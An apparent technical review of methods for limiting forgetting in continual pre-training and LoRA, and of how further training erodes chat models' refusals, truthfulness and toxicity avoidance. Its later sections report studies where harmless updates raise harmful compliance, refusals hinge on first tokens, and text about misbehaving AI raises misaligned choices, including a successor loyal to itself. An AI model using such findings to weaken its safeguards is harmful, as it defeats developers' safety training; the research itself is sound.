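Finding surprising examples also takes a forward pass over all the data, and in raw web text the passages with the highest loss are often garbled. On present evidence, random selection from a varied collection is the safer choice for continual pre-training.

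### Can replay damage code?

Meng (2026) reports in *Beyond Retention* that replay helps some old abilities and harms others. Meng used LoRA to fine-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four tasks in sequence: classifying opinions, summarizing meetings, completing Python code and answering science questions. After the last task, replay raised accuracy on opinions from 63% to 76% but lowered it on code from 10.5% to 8.4%. It also reduced learning somewhat, with accuracy on the science questions at 67%, compared with 73% without replay.

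Meng argues that code depends on precise settings of the weights, which mixed training disturbs. The evidence for this is weak, because the gap is about two points, all the code scores are very low, and the results have no error bars. One of the comparison methods also casts doubt on it. The paper's remedy first trains a temporary copy of the model on old examples to find directions worth protecting, then keeps the new update out of those directions. The comparison method omits the second step, which, as the procedure is described, makes it ordinary training on one task after another. Yet it scored 8.4% on code and 51% on opinions, while ordinary training scored 10.5% and 63%. Either the two runs differed in some way the paper doesn't describe, or chance alone can produce gaps as large as the supposed damage.

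The experiment is still a reason to measure each old ability separately. An average over the three old tasks would have risen with replay and hidden the drop in code. In continual pre-training, a developer who needs the model to write code should include code in the replay mixture and test coding separately.

### When the original data are closed

Most developers can't replay the original training data because few companies publish it. They usually substitute a public mix of web pages, encyclopedia articles, code and other material covering what the model should remain good at. The mix has to exercise the same abilities as the original data, but it doesn't have to contain the same documents. Its proportions may matter too, as Guo and colleagues suspected when their medical recipe did poorly on Llama-3-8B.

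The old model can also generate the replay text, an approach known in earlier work on continual learning as generative replay. For 20 billion new tokens with 5% replay, it would have to generate about a billion tokens. This would take roughly 30 GPU-hours if generation used the hardware as efficiently as training does, but it often doesn't. The generated text reflects what the model tends to produce, so rare knowledge and rare languages may hardly appear in it.

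A broad new corpus may already contain enough old material to protect old abilities, and Öncel and colleagues suspect that their recrawled web pages did. A developer can check this by measuring the loss on varied public text during the run. If the loss starts to rise on one kind of text, that kind belongs in the replay mixture.

### Training only rarely used memory

Another approach is to store new material in parameters that old inputs seldom use. Ordinary weight matrices have few such parameters, since every token passes through all of the matrices. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a model with memory layers. Each layer has a very large number of slots, and each token uses only a handful of them. The method trains only the slots that the new material uses heavily and pre-training text seldom uses.

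The researchers taught the model new facts and then measured forgetting on NaturalQuestions, a test of general factual knowledge. When the model had learned the same amount with each method, its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA, and 11% after the sparse update. The sparse update's much smaller loss supports the earlier argument that the choice of parameters to update matters more than their number.

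However, Llama, Qwen and most other open models have no memory layers, so a developer has to start from a model built with them or train new ones. The two baselines' losses are also far larger than those in Biderman and colleagues' continual pre-training on code. Learning a small set of facts very thoroughly is a harsh test, and sparse updates might have a smaller advantage on a large, varied corpus, where new text would use more of the slots.

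### Penalizing changes to important weights

A developer can also let training change any adapter weight but charge more for changing the important ones. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, do this with LaLoRA, which adds a penalty to the ordinary LoRA loss:

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − μᵢ)².

Here wᵢ is one number in A or B, μᵢ is its value before training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ estimates the curvature of the old loss. To compute it, the developer runs a few batches of old data through the model, takes the gradient for each wᵢ, squares it and adds up the results. The penalty is ½d′Hd with only the diagonal of H kept. It comes from elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 method for whole networks, but applying it only to the adapter takes less memory. For rank 16 on Llama-2-7B, storing F and μ takes about 320 MB.

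Sliwa and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K with rank-16 LoRA and measured old abilities with HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge. For comparison, they also used a penalty that treats all the weights alike. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Update | Old abilities | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA without a penalty | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| LaLoRA, set for learning | 63.5% | 25.3% |
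| LaLoRA, set for retention | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| Plain penalty, set for learning | 63.3% | 24.8% |
| Plain penalty, set for retention | 65.7% | 18.4% |

LaLoRA scored four points higher than LoRA on old abilities, and its GSM8K score was lower by an amount within the variation between runs. Curvature information helped mainly when the penalty was strong. At weaker settings, the plain penalty did about as well and needed no old data.

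Llama's pre-training data are closed, so the researchers estimated the curvature from the same three datasets they used to measure retention. This favors the method, though the estimate generalized to some extent. Forgetting still fell on all three tests when the estimate came from only WinoGrande or only ARC-Challenge. A single batch from each dataset was enough. The researchers propose that companies publish a curvature estimate with each open model, so that others could protect its abilities without seeing the training data.

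Finding λ takes the most compute. Sliwa and colleagues tried seven values between one and a million, and each requires its own training run. The method also leaves part of the adapter unprotected. B starts at zero, so the gradients for A are zero at that point too. If F comes from the starting adapter, as the method specifies, the penalty protects B but not A. As A changes, the estimates for B go out of date. During a long continual pre-training run, the developer might have to remeasure F several times, and no one has tested whether that would be enough.

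### Filtering the update

Yang, Liao and colleagues (2026) propose *SLoRA*, a method that needs no old data or gradients. They argue that LoRA updates pick up noise, which accumulates over a sequence of tasks and interferes with earlier ones. In an experiment with two tasks, removing the less important components of the second task's update improved performance on the first. SLoRA compares an update's directions with those of the base model to decide which components are noise. One version works during a sequence of tasks and another afterwards.

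Yang and colleagues report up to 12% higher final accuracy, 29% less forgetting, and the removal of over 30% of the LoRA parameters. "Up to" describes the best case, so the typical gain is smaller. Removing part of an update also shrinks it, which reduces forgetting by itself. Shuttleworth and colleagues got a similar benefit by weakening the strongest new directions, which makes it less likely that weak noise alone explains the forgetting. A fair test would compare the filter with scaling the whole update down to the same size.

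The method could fail when new text needs directions that the base model lacks. For instance, if the text is in an unfamiliar language, a filter based on similarity to the old weights might treat new knowledge as noise. The experiments used sequences of tasks, so they do not show how the method performs in long training on raw text.

### Scaling back a finished update

The simplest correction is to move the finished model part of the way back to the old one:

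W(α) = W₀ + α(W* − W₀).

α scales the update from the old weights W₀ to the new weights W*, so α = 0 gives the old model and α = 1 the new one. Halving the update can keep most of the gain while removing much of the forgetting, because the loss on old data grows with the square of the distance from W₀, while the loss on new data flattens out near its minimum. In the two-weight example without replay, halving the update keeps three-quarters of the gain and removes three-quarters of the forgetting.

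Huang and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, orthogonal updates, full updates and LoRA all often overshot their best trade-off. Models saved during training followed a differently shaped curve from interpolated ones, so stopping earlier did not have the same effect as scaling the update back. The two curves would coincide in the two-weight example, where training moves in a straight line, but the path of a real run bends.

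The right way to move a model back toward its original weights depends on the kind of update. For LoRA, a developer only has to lower one scaling constant. For orthogonal fine-tuning, averaging two rotations doesn't give a rotation, so Huang and colleagues reduce the rotation itself. With this method at a strength of 0.3, Qwen scored 45.8% in mathematics and 48.6% on general tests, compared with 43.9% on both with ordinary interpolation.

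They also noticed that later layers had rotated much further than early ones, and tried rewinding each layer by a different amount. One version brings all the layers towards the average strength of the first five. In medicine, it scored 50.0% on the target tests and 47.6% on the general ones, up from 48.6% and 42.4% for the finished update. But scaling every layer to 0.4 gave 48.8% and 48.2%, and in mathematics uniform scaling scored higher on both. Rewinding by layer saves the developer from testing many strengths, though it isn't consistently better than uniform scaling.

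Scaling back the update needs no further training, only a copy of the old weights and enough testing to choose α. A developer should choose α on different questions from those used for the final report, or the result will look better than it is. Scaling back may work better for skills than for facts, because a weaker update could lower the probability of parts of a barely learned name below 0.5, the level above which correct recitation is guaranteed. After long continual pre-training, the old and new weights may be so far apart that models between them perform badly. Huang and colleagues did not test that case.

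### Removing the harmful part afterwards

Interpolation shrinks useful and harmful changes alike. JANUS, which Zheng, Tao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Past, Future, All at Once*, tries to remove only the harmful ones. The developer takes a small number of old examples, 256 in the experiments, and computes the gradient of the loss on each. These gradients form the rows of a matrix J for each layer. The corrected update is

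d_new = d − J′(JJ′)⁻¹Jd,

where d is the finished update written as one long column. The formula removes whatever part of d lies along any of the gradients. Suppose there are two weights and one old example with a gradient of (1, 0). An update of (0.1, 0.1) then becomes (0, 0.1), which no longer changes the loss on that example, at least for a small step.

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, and 256 examples rule out at most 256 directions of change, which leaves plenty of room for new learning. A stricter method, which keeps the layer's output the same for every old input, can leave no room for new learning when those inputs are varied. JANUS also works when the average old gradient is zero, since the gradients of single examples can still be large and cancel out in the average.

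Gradients change as the weights move, so one correction is valid only near the old model. JANUS therefore moves from the old weights towards the new ones in several steps. It recomputes the gradients after each step and takes a shorter step whenever their direction has changed too much. Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned for mathematics with LoRA, retained on average 57% of its original performance on three tests of factual knowledge. A single correction raised this to 69%, and the full procedure raised it to 90%.

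The detailed scores, averaged over three runs, show how little learning this cost.

| Model and test | Original | After fine-tuning | After JANUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B with LoRA, TriviaQA | 61.7 | 54.7 | 58.5 |
| Same, NQ open | 21.9 | 7.9 | 20.5 |
| Same, GSM8K (new skill) | – | 75.5 | 75.4 |
| Llama-2-7B with PiSSA, TriviaQA | 52.5 | 41.6 | 47.3 |
| Same, NQ open | 19.0 | 3.3 | 16.1 |
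| Same, GSM8K (new skill) | – | 51.7 | 51.2 |

For Llama-2-7B, Zheng and colleagues report an average retention of 106%, but a third test, WebQS, raises that average considerably because its score rose from a very low 5.8 to 8.4. On the two tests in the table, JANUS still recovered much of the loss, raising retention from 48% to 87%. The correction added no facts to the model, so the knowledge must have survived fine-tuning in some form. Scores on NQ open may have fallen so far partly because the fine-tuned models answered in a different style, which a few directions in the weights could control.

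For a 7B model, the correction needs up to 40 GB of disk space and about half an hour on one A100, a small fraction of the compute for a full update on a billion tokens. However, it protects only what the old examples represent, and 256 examples can't cover everything a language model has learned. Zheng and colleagues expect the procedure to need many small steps when the new data are very different from the old. They tested only Llama models and only a single round of fine-tuning. Correcting an update from billions of tokens of raw text would be much harder.

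### Comparing the measures

In the table, "own test" means that the evidence comes from the researchers who proposed the measure.

| Measure | Extra data | Extra compute | Kind of training tested | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with a re-warmed learning rate | Old text or a stand-in | 1% to about 50% more tokens | Continual pre-training | Several groups support replay, but they disagree on the share |
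| Surprise-based selection | Stored old examples | One forward pass over the data, plus replay | Fine-tuning; no gain in a small continual pre-training test | Two earlier studies found that similar rules did worse than random selection |
| Sparse memory updates | A sample of pre-training text, to see which slots it uses | Small during the update, but the model needs memory layers | Fine-tuning on new facts | Own test |
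| LaLoRA | A few batches of old or similar data | Small per run, but several runs to set λ | Fine-tuning | Own test |
| SLoRA | None | No retraining | Fine-tuning on sequences of tasks | Own test |
| Interpolation and rewinding | Test questions to choose the strength | Testing only | Fine-tuning | Own test, with a related result from Shuttleworth and colleagues |
| JANUS | 256 old examples | About half an hour on one GPU for a 7B model | Fine-tuning | Own test |

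## How does a chat model's behaviour change?

Continual pre-training on raw text can undo part of a chat model's training while its scores on knowledge tests stay level or rise. In the most direct experiment, Llama-2-7b-chat was trained on a billion tokens of Chinese text, after which it repeated itself far more and gave more toxic answers when prompted in Chinese. LoRA reduced these changes at a low learning rate, but not at one ten times higher. Developers can try to protect chat behaviour by updating the base model instead, by turning the training text into dialogue, or by replaying examples of refusals, but most of the evidence for these remedies comes from studies of fine-tuning.

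### Why chat behaviour is easy to disturb

A chat model learns language and facts from a large amount of text, and learns to act as an assistant only at the end, from much less. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Fine-tuning on conversations then used about 4 billion tokens, or 0.7% as many. Of the 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 dealt with safety.

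Training on raw text does little to preserve what a chat model learned from the conversations it was fine-tuned on. A news page, for example, has no user or assistant and hardly ever contains a refusal. The ordinary sentences in web pages help preserve the model's general language ability, but not its tendency to refuse some requests.

Training on raw text may even work against chat behaviour. Chat training teaches a model to favour the tone and layout of an assistant's answers, which probably makes it worse at predicting ordinary web pages. Undoing some of that training is one quick way to lower the loss on those pages. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work on a related tendency, alignment elasticity, in which models that are trained further return to behaviour they learned in pre-training.

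Refusals are also fragile because they depend heavily on how a response begins. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens. Suppose a model responds to a harmful request by starting with "I can't" with probability 0.55 and "Sure" with probability 0.45. Moving 0.06 from "I can't" to "Sure" would barely change the average loss, but it would make "Sure" the more likely start, and a model that starts that way will usually go on to answer the request.

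### A billion tokens of Chinese

Li and Lee compared a full update of Llama-2-7b-chat with ten partial ones, all on the same billion tokens of Traditional Chinese from websites and news pages. The learning rate was constant at 0.00003, except in second runs of LoRA and (IA)³, which used 0.0003. LoRA had a rank of 8 and adapted only two of the attention matrices in each layer, so it trained 4.2 million parameters, or 0.06% of the model.

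They then prompted each model with 2,000 sentences from TED talks, in English and in Chinese. They recorded the language of each answer and measured repetition as the share of four-token sequences in the prompt and answer that were duplicates. To test toxicity, they prompted the models with statements about minority groups, machine-translated the answers into English, and ran a toxicity classifier on them. They measured truthfulness as the share of probability that a model gave to true answers over false ones.

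In the table, the first three columns of figures are for Chinese prompts and the last two are for English tests.

| Model | Answers in Chinese | Repetition | Toxic answers | Truthfulness | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before chat training | 79.5% | 0.80 | 24.80% | 39.0 | 46.5 |
| Original chat model | 1.0% | 0.10 | 0.22% | 44.6 | 46.6 |
| Full update | 83.5% | 0.55 | 5.74% | 40.2 | 49.1 |
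| First ten layers frozen | 89.2% | 0.60 | 7.12% | 41.7 | 49.1 |
| Last ten layers frozen | 76.3% | 0.52 | 4.69% | 40.4 | 49.4 |
| Attention or feed-forward modules frozen or trained alone (four runs) | 58.5–63.8% | 0.40–0.44 | 3.15–3.39% | 40.8–41.6 | 46.9–49.4 |
| LoRA, rate 0.00003 | 28.9% | 0.24 | 0.79% | 43.6 | 47.1 |
| LoRA, rate 0.0003 | 90.9% | 0.62 | 7.97% | 42.5 | 47.4 |
| (IA)³, rate 0.00003 | 1.1% | 0.11 | 0.17% | 44.2 | 47.0 |
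| (IA)³, rate 0.0003 | 4.1% | 0.14 | 0.11% | 43.0 | 46.2 |

The full update moved the chat model part of the way back to the base model. It removed 4.4 points of the 5.6-point gap in truthfulness between the two, about two-thirds of the gap in repetition, and a little over a fifth of the gap in toxicity. The new training text scored only 0.14 on the repetition measure, so the model can't have copied the repetition from it.

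A developer who checked only knowledge scores would have missed these changes. After the full update, the MMLU score rose by 2.5 points and the score on a Chinese counterpart rose by 0.5. Scores on two English tests of science and common sense fell by 1.6 and 1.0 points. According to the paper's text, almost all the updated models improved on these two tests, but its figures show small declines for most of them. These multiple-choice tests never require the model to write an answer, so it can do well on them and still get stuck in a loop when answering a question.

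The fully updated model's behaviour changed mostly in the language of the new text, so testing it with English prompts would also have revealed little. It still answered those prompts in English, with a repetition score of 0.14 compared with 0.08 before the update, and only 0.05% of its answers were toxic.

### How much of the change is a change of language?

The original chat model answered Chinese prompts in English 99% of the time. A developer who trains it on Chinese text probably wants it to answer in Chinese, so the switch in language is at least partly intended. The repetition is an unwanted side effect, but it is hard to separate from the language switch.

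A rough calculation shows how closely repetition is linked to the language of the answers. If a model's English answers still repeat as much as the original's did, with a score of 0.10, then its Chinese answers must have averaged about 0.64 after the full update, 0.60 after LoRA at the low rate, 0.67 after LoRA at the high rate, and between 0.61 and 0.66 after the six updates that froze layers or modules. So LoRA at the low rate seems to have reduced repetition mainly by leaving the model answering in English. When that model did answer in Chinese, it repeated itself almost as much as the fully updated model.

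The original model answered in Chinese only about 19 times in 2,000, too few to show whether it already had this problem. Some of the apparent forgetting may be an existing weakness in Chinese that the update exposed. Li and Lee could have checked this by instructing the original model to answer in Chinese.

The same explanation fits toxicity less well. Dividing the share of toxic answers by the share of Chinese answers gives about 7% for the full update, 9% for LoRA at the high rate and 3% for LoRA at the low rate. These ratios are approximate because the two shares come from different sets of prompts, but LoRA at the low rate seems to have preserved more of the model's tendency to avoid toxic answers in Chinese.

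### The learning rate mattered more than the method

LoRA looks much safer than the full update when both use the same learning rate. At ten times that rate, LoRA caused more repetition and toxicity than the full update did at the original rate. LoRA usually needs a rate about ten times as high to learn well, so the second comparison is more realistic. But Li and Lee ran the full update at only one rate, so their results don't show that LoRA is worse when both methods are well tuned.

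The high-rate LoRA run ended up very close to the run that froze the first ten layers, although it trained 4.2 million parameters rather than 4.7 billion. The two had nearly the same share of Chinese answers, the same repetition and similar toxicity. Most of these updates seem to have changed the model's behaviour in much the same way, but by different amounts. English truthfulness is a partial exception, since high-rate LoRA kept 2.3 points more than the full update did.

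At an estimated two bits per parameter, the LoRA adapter could store about 8 million bits, less than 1% of what memorizing the corpus would take. It still changed the model's behaviour as much as a full update did, so learning to answer in Chinese, or to stop sounding like an assistant, evidently takes very little capacity.

(IA)³ preserved the original behaviour at both rates but barely taught the model to answer in Chinese. The experiment has no good measure of what the models learned from the text, such as the loss on unseen Chinese pages, so it can't show whether any method had a better trade-off curve. Scores on the Chinese knowledge test ranged only from 31.8 to 33.8, and the original model scored 32.9.

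### Later tests on raw text

Llama-2-7b-chat dates from 2023, and later studies have trained newer chat models on raw text. In *IKnow*, Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B on two small collections, 3,000 news-style articles and 50 scientific papers. They then asked the models questions about those documents and scored how closely the answers matched the correct ones, from 0 to 100.

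With the articles, a full update on plain text lowered Llama's score from 34.7 to 0.2, which suggests the model no longer produced usable answers. LoRA on the same text raised the score to 37.2. This result comes from a single run, so it is weaker evidence for LoRA than it looks. With the scientific papers, Llama scored 39.5 before training, 39.4 after the full update and 39.9 after LoRA. Qwen's scores changed by less than a point in every case, so a badly chosen learning rate may have caused Llama's drop to 0.2.

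Mousavi and colleagues also trained chat models on raw text, with LoRA, and found that general ability dropped from the first epoch. Neither study measured refusals or toxicity, so they can't show whether Li and Lee's results would hold for current chat models, which have often had much longer chat training and reinforcement learning. More thorough chat training might be harder to undo, or it might give the model more behaviour to lose. Testing this would require several learning rates for each method, prompts in both the old and new languages, and a measure of what the model learned.

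### Safety from the start of pre-training

How much of a model's safety an update destroys may depend on when the model learned it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Pretraining* with 1.7-billion-parameter models. For the pre-training data, they rewrote harmful web pages to add context and explain the dangers, turned the worst ones into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and wrote educational texts about why such requests are wrong.

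The ordinary and specially trained models then had the same chat training, which included refusals, and afterwards both rarely complied with harmful requests. The researchers next fine-tuned them on the harmless mathematics problems in GSM8K. The ordinary model's rate of harmful compliance nearly quadrupled, to 38.8%, while the rate for the model trained with the full safety method was about 8%.

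| Pre-training data | Harmful compliance after fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten harmful ones | 33.6% |
| Same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Same, with moral education | 20.0% |

The new data alone therefore cut harmful compliance by about half. The rest of the improvement came from a warning tag that the researchers inserted into harmful passages during pre-training. A generation method can then avoid continuations likely to produce the tag. When they introduced the tag only during chat training, harmful compliance after the mathematics was about 30%, so the tag worked much better when the model learned it during pre-training.

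Removing harmful pages without replacing them made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it.

This experiment used fine-tuning on small models. Most developers also can't apply its remedy, because they start from a finished model and can't repeat its pre-training. They can still use the result when choosing which model to adapt, because two chat models that refuse equally often at first may refuse at very different rates after the same harmless update.

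### What the new text teaches about AI

Raw text can also change behaviour through its content. Tice and colleagues continued pre-training base models on one billion tokens. Half were replayed from earlier training, and the other half were synthetic articles, stories and research papers about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one version of the synthetic text and badly in the other. The researchers call this stage the last 1% of base training, though one billion out of 551 billion tokens is closer to 0.2%.

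The researchers tested the models with 4,174 short scenarios, each offering an aligned and a misaligned choice. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Among models whose earlier pre-training had left out most discussion of AI, the added text about well-behaved systems cut the rate of misaligned choices from 31% to 3%. On other questions, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the rate fell from 22% to 1.5%. Text about badly behaved systems raised the rate.

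Part of the effect lasted through chat training. Afterwards, a model that had received the good examples late, on top of ordinary pre-training, made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time. A model that had received about ten times as many, spread over the whole of pre-training, did so 13.2% of the time. In a separate comparison with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rate was 9% for the model with good examples throughout and 34% for a model without them.

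After chat training, the model given the late update averaged 0.47 on seven general tests, compared with 0.49 for the model without the added text. The MMLU score was 0.47 rather than 0.53, a considerable drop, although Tice and colleagues describe this test as largely unaffected. They trained one model per setting, so chance could account for some of the decline.

These results come from full updates of base models and may not apply to LoRA or to a finished chat model. Choosing the better of two written options is also much easier than behaving well in a long task. The training text was unusually concentrated, since every document described how an AI system acts and many described situations like those in the test. General fiction with kind AI characters had much less effect.

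A corpus of recent news will contain a lot of writing about AI, much of it about failures and misuse, but this writing is unlikely to make up half the tokens. It is unknown whether an ordinary corpus shifts a model in this way. In the experiment, though, 500 million tokens on one theme were enough to change how the models answered, so a developer can't judge the risk from the size of the corpus alone.

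### Updating the base model and restoring the chat behaviour

The damage that Li and Lee measured comes from training a chat model on raw text. A developer can avoid it by continuing to pre-train the base model and then repeating the chat training, which Li and Lee describe as the conventional order. Repeating the chat training requires a good set of conversations, though, and can cost more than the update itself. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned on 4 billion tokens of conversation, four times the size of Li and Lee's whole corpus.

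William Fleshman and Benjamin Van Durme proposed a much cheaper version in 2024. The developer updates the base model and then adds back the difference between the original chat and base models, which is known as an instruction vector:

W_new = W_updated base + (W_chat − W_base).

Rearranging the terms gives

W_new = W_chat + (W_updated base − W_base),

so the method takes an update that was trained on the base model and applies it to the chat model. With LoRA, the developer simply trains an adapter on the base model and attaches it to the chat model. Neither version needs any conversations or further training.

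The transferred update can still damage chat behaviour, because the curvature formula applies to any change in the weights. But the base model has no chat behaviour for training on raw text to undo, so an update learned on it should contain less of the harmful component. The method is most likely to fail when the update is large, because the instruction vector was computed for the old base model and may no longer suit the new one.

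Zhang and colleagues credit the method with recovering instruction-following, but point out that it can't work when a developer has published only the chat model. They give Microsoft's Phi-4 as an example.

### Turning raw text into dialogue

Zhang and colleagues' own method, IKnow, doesn't need the base model. It turns each sentence of the new text into an exercise in the chat model's usual format. In one kind of exercise, the user's message contains a sentence with a missing phrase, and the response supplies the phrase. In another, the message asks for the subject, verb and object of a sentence, or gives these and asks for the sentence. Software creates the exercises by analysing each sentence's grammar. Training on them counts as fine-tuning because the loss covers only the responses, even though all the material comes from raw text.

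The table shows scores on questions about the news-style articles. Both models had already had chat training.

| Training | Llama, full update | Llama, LoRA | Qwen, full update | Qwen, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 34.7 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| Plain text | 0.2 | 37.2 | 28.8 | 29.3 |
| Missing token | 35.5 | 28.1 | 31.7 | 31.9 |
| Missing phrase | 35.6 | 38.6 | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| Subject, verb and object | 36.8 | 34.3 | 29.4 | 29.5 |

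When the scientific papers are included, the dialogue format beat plain text in 19 of 24 comparisons. Plain text won the other five, all of them among the six comparisons that used LoRA to update Llama. Many developers would choose that combination, and for it the results mostly favour leaving the text as it is. But each result comes from a single run, and many of the differences are under a point.

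The exercises provide less training per token than plain text. A sentence of 25 tokens gives the model 25 predictions to learn from as plain text, but a missing phrase may give it only three or four, and the model still has to process the whole sentence. The extra computation hardly matters for 50 papers, but for billions of tokens it would use up much of what a partial update saves. Zhang and colleagues tested only question answering, so it isn't yet known whether the format preserves refusals.

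### Replaying refusals

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat safety as a previously learned task that a model can forget, and they apply standard continual-learning methods to it. They taught Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests using 10,000 examples, half of which were harmless requests that only sounded dangerous, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. They then fine-tuned it with rank-8 LoRA on mathematics, film reviews or code. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning, then the score on the new task.

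| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |

Dark experience replay stores harmful requests with the safe model's scores for every possible next token, and penalizes any change in those scores. A-GEM, a more efficient variant of Gradient Episodic Memory, removes the part of each training step that would raise the loss on stored examples. Learning without forgetting needs no old examples, and keeps the model's internal activations on the new data close to the safe model's.

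Elastic weight consolidation, the curvature penalty that LaLoRA builds on, did little to protect refusals during training on mathematics, and it more than halved the score on code.

Dark experience replay worked well with few stored examples. For mathematics, it used only 250, or 5% of the new data. In a harder test, where a tenth of the new data was harmful, cutting the number to 50 raised harmful compliance from 2.3% to 3.5%. However, the model trained with replay in that test also refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% for ordinary LoRA and 3.0% for learning without forgetting. Over-refusal is also a change in behaviour, so developers have to measure it as well as harmful compliance.

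A similar approach might work in continual pre-training, where a few thousand refusals would add almost nothing to a corpus of a billion tokens. The examples would probably have to cover the language of the new text. Li and Lee's models stayed safe when prompted in English but became less safe in Chinese, so English refusals alone might not preserve safety in Chinese. Alssum and colleagues didn't test training on raw text, where a few hundred examples would have to counteract the effects of many more training steps.

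### Several updates in a row

Guo, Wu and Yiu fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with rank-16 LoRA on one field after another, using about 5,000 examples for each. Their safety score averages measures of refusal, truthfulness and freedom from bias.

| Method | Original | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| LoRA with 10% safety data | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
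| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

After the first three fields, the model trained with ordinary LoRA had lost more than half its safety score, but its MMLU score had only fallen from 46.1 to 44.8. As in Li and Lee's experiment, knowledge scores did not show how much the model's behaviour had changed.

SafeAnchor tries to find the directions in the adapter that matter for safety by computing gradients on 500 safety examples and picking the few directions in which those gradients are strongest. About eight per layer were enough to account for 90% of the variation. During training, it removes most of each step's movement along these directions and penalizes changes in how the model responds to the safety examples. After training on each field, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests and briefly retrains it if refusals have dropped by more than 5%.

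Blocking the important directions accounted for most of the method's benefit. With this part alone, the score after three fields was 82.4, compared with 85.2 for the full version. The average score on the new fields was 61.4, just below ordinary LoRA's 62.7, and each training step took about 18% longer.

The absolute safety scores are doubtful. Truthfulness would have to score at least 74 for the three parts to average 91.4, even if the other two were perfect. Li and Lee measured 44.6 for the same model on the same test. Guo, Wu and Yiu may have scored truthfulness differently, which would make the totals hard to interpret but would not affect the comparison between methods.

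The 10% of safety data also protected the model much less than Alssum and colleagues' results suggest. Their dark experience replay stopped nearly all harmful compliance with half that share. The two experiments differ in the safety score, the number of updates, the form of replay and the learning rate, which was four times as high in the SafeAnchor experiment. A share of replayed refusals that worked at one learning rate, or for one update, may therefore not be enough at another rate or for the next update.

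## Can the change in behaviour be predicted or caught?

Nobody can yet reliably predict how further training will change a language model's behaviour, but a developer can catch large changes by running the same tests before and after the update. Some warning signs can be measured in advance. For example, training on text to which the old model assigns a very low probability tends to affect its answers to other questions. These signs help a developer decide where to look, but they don't show how large the change will be. Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning. In one case of continual pre-training, about one in six of a model's answers on a news test changed, while its accuracy stayed almost the same.

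### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

People who call an update unpredictable may mean that nobody knows whether a behaviour such as truthfulness will rise or fall, that nobody knows which behaviours will change, or that the same recipe produces a different model on each run. Runs differ because of the random seed, a number that sets the order of the training examples and, in LoRA, the starting values of A.

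Testing the finished model shows the direction of any change in behaviour that the tests cover. When it is unclear which behaviours will change, a wide range of tests is needed. Only repeating the training shows how much the results vary between runs.

### Fifteen kinds of behaviour

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, looked at both the direction and the place of the change. They fine-tuned four chat models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming problems, updating all the weights. They then measured 15 kinds of behaviour, including refusals, truthfulness, toxicity and agreement with the user's opinions. This gave 60 combinations of model and behaviour, with the results for each averaged over the two training subjects.

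Scores moved by an average of 5.0 percentage points, up or down. The changes ranged from −26 to +18 points, with 28 scores rising, 30 falling and two staying the same. If you knew only that a model had trained on mathematics or code, you could guess whether a given score had risen or fallen little better than chance.

It was somewhat easier to predict where the behaviour would change. The largest changes were in safety and in what the researchers call controllability, which includes answers about shutdown, power and self-preservation. But these tests may exaggerate the change. In many of them, the model chooses between answers A and B. If it began to favour one letter, its score on a balanced test would move towards 50%, whatever the questions were about.

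When the same models learned from the same subjects by reinforcement learning, the average change was only 1.5 points. The training objective had a large effect, as in Huang and colleagues' comparison, so these averages may not hold for continual pre-training.

Stopping early would not have prevented all the changes. On one model, instruction-following had already fallen by 7.4 points at the first checkpoint the researchers tested and was down 11.8 points at the end. Agreement with the user's opinions got worse early in training and then partly recovered.

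### What an adapter's name predicts

Developers often choose a LoRA adapter by its label, such as "instruction-tuned". Zou (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following*, tested whether the label predicts what improves by comparing an adapter trained on instructions with one trained on numerical reasoning. The instruction adapter raised the share of correct numerical answers from 13% to 63%, while the numerical adapter raised it to 31%. But the instruction adapter lowered the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction from 25% to 14%.

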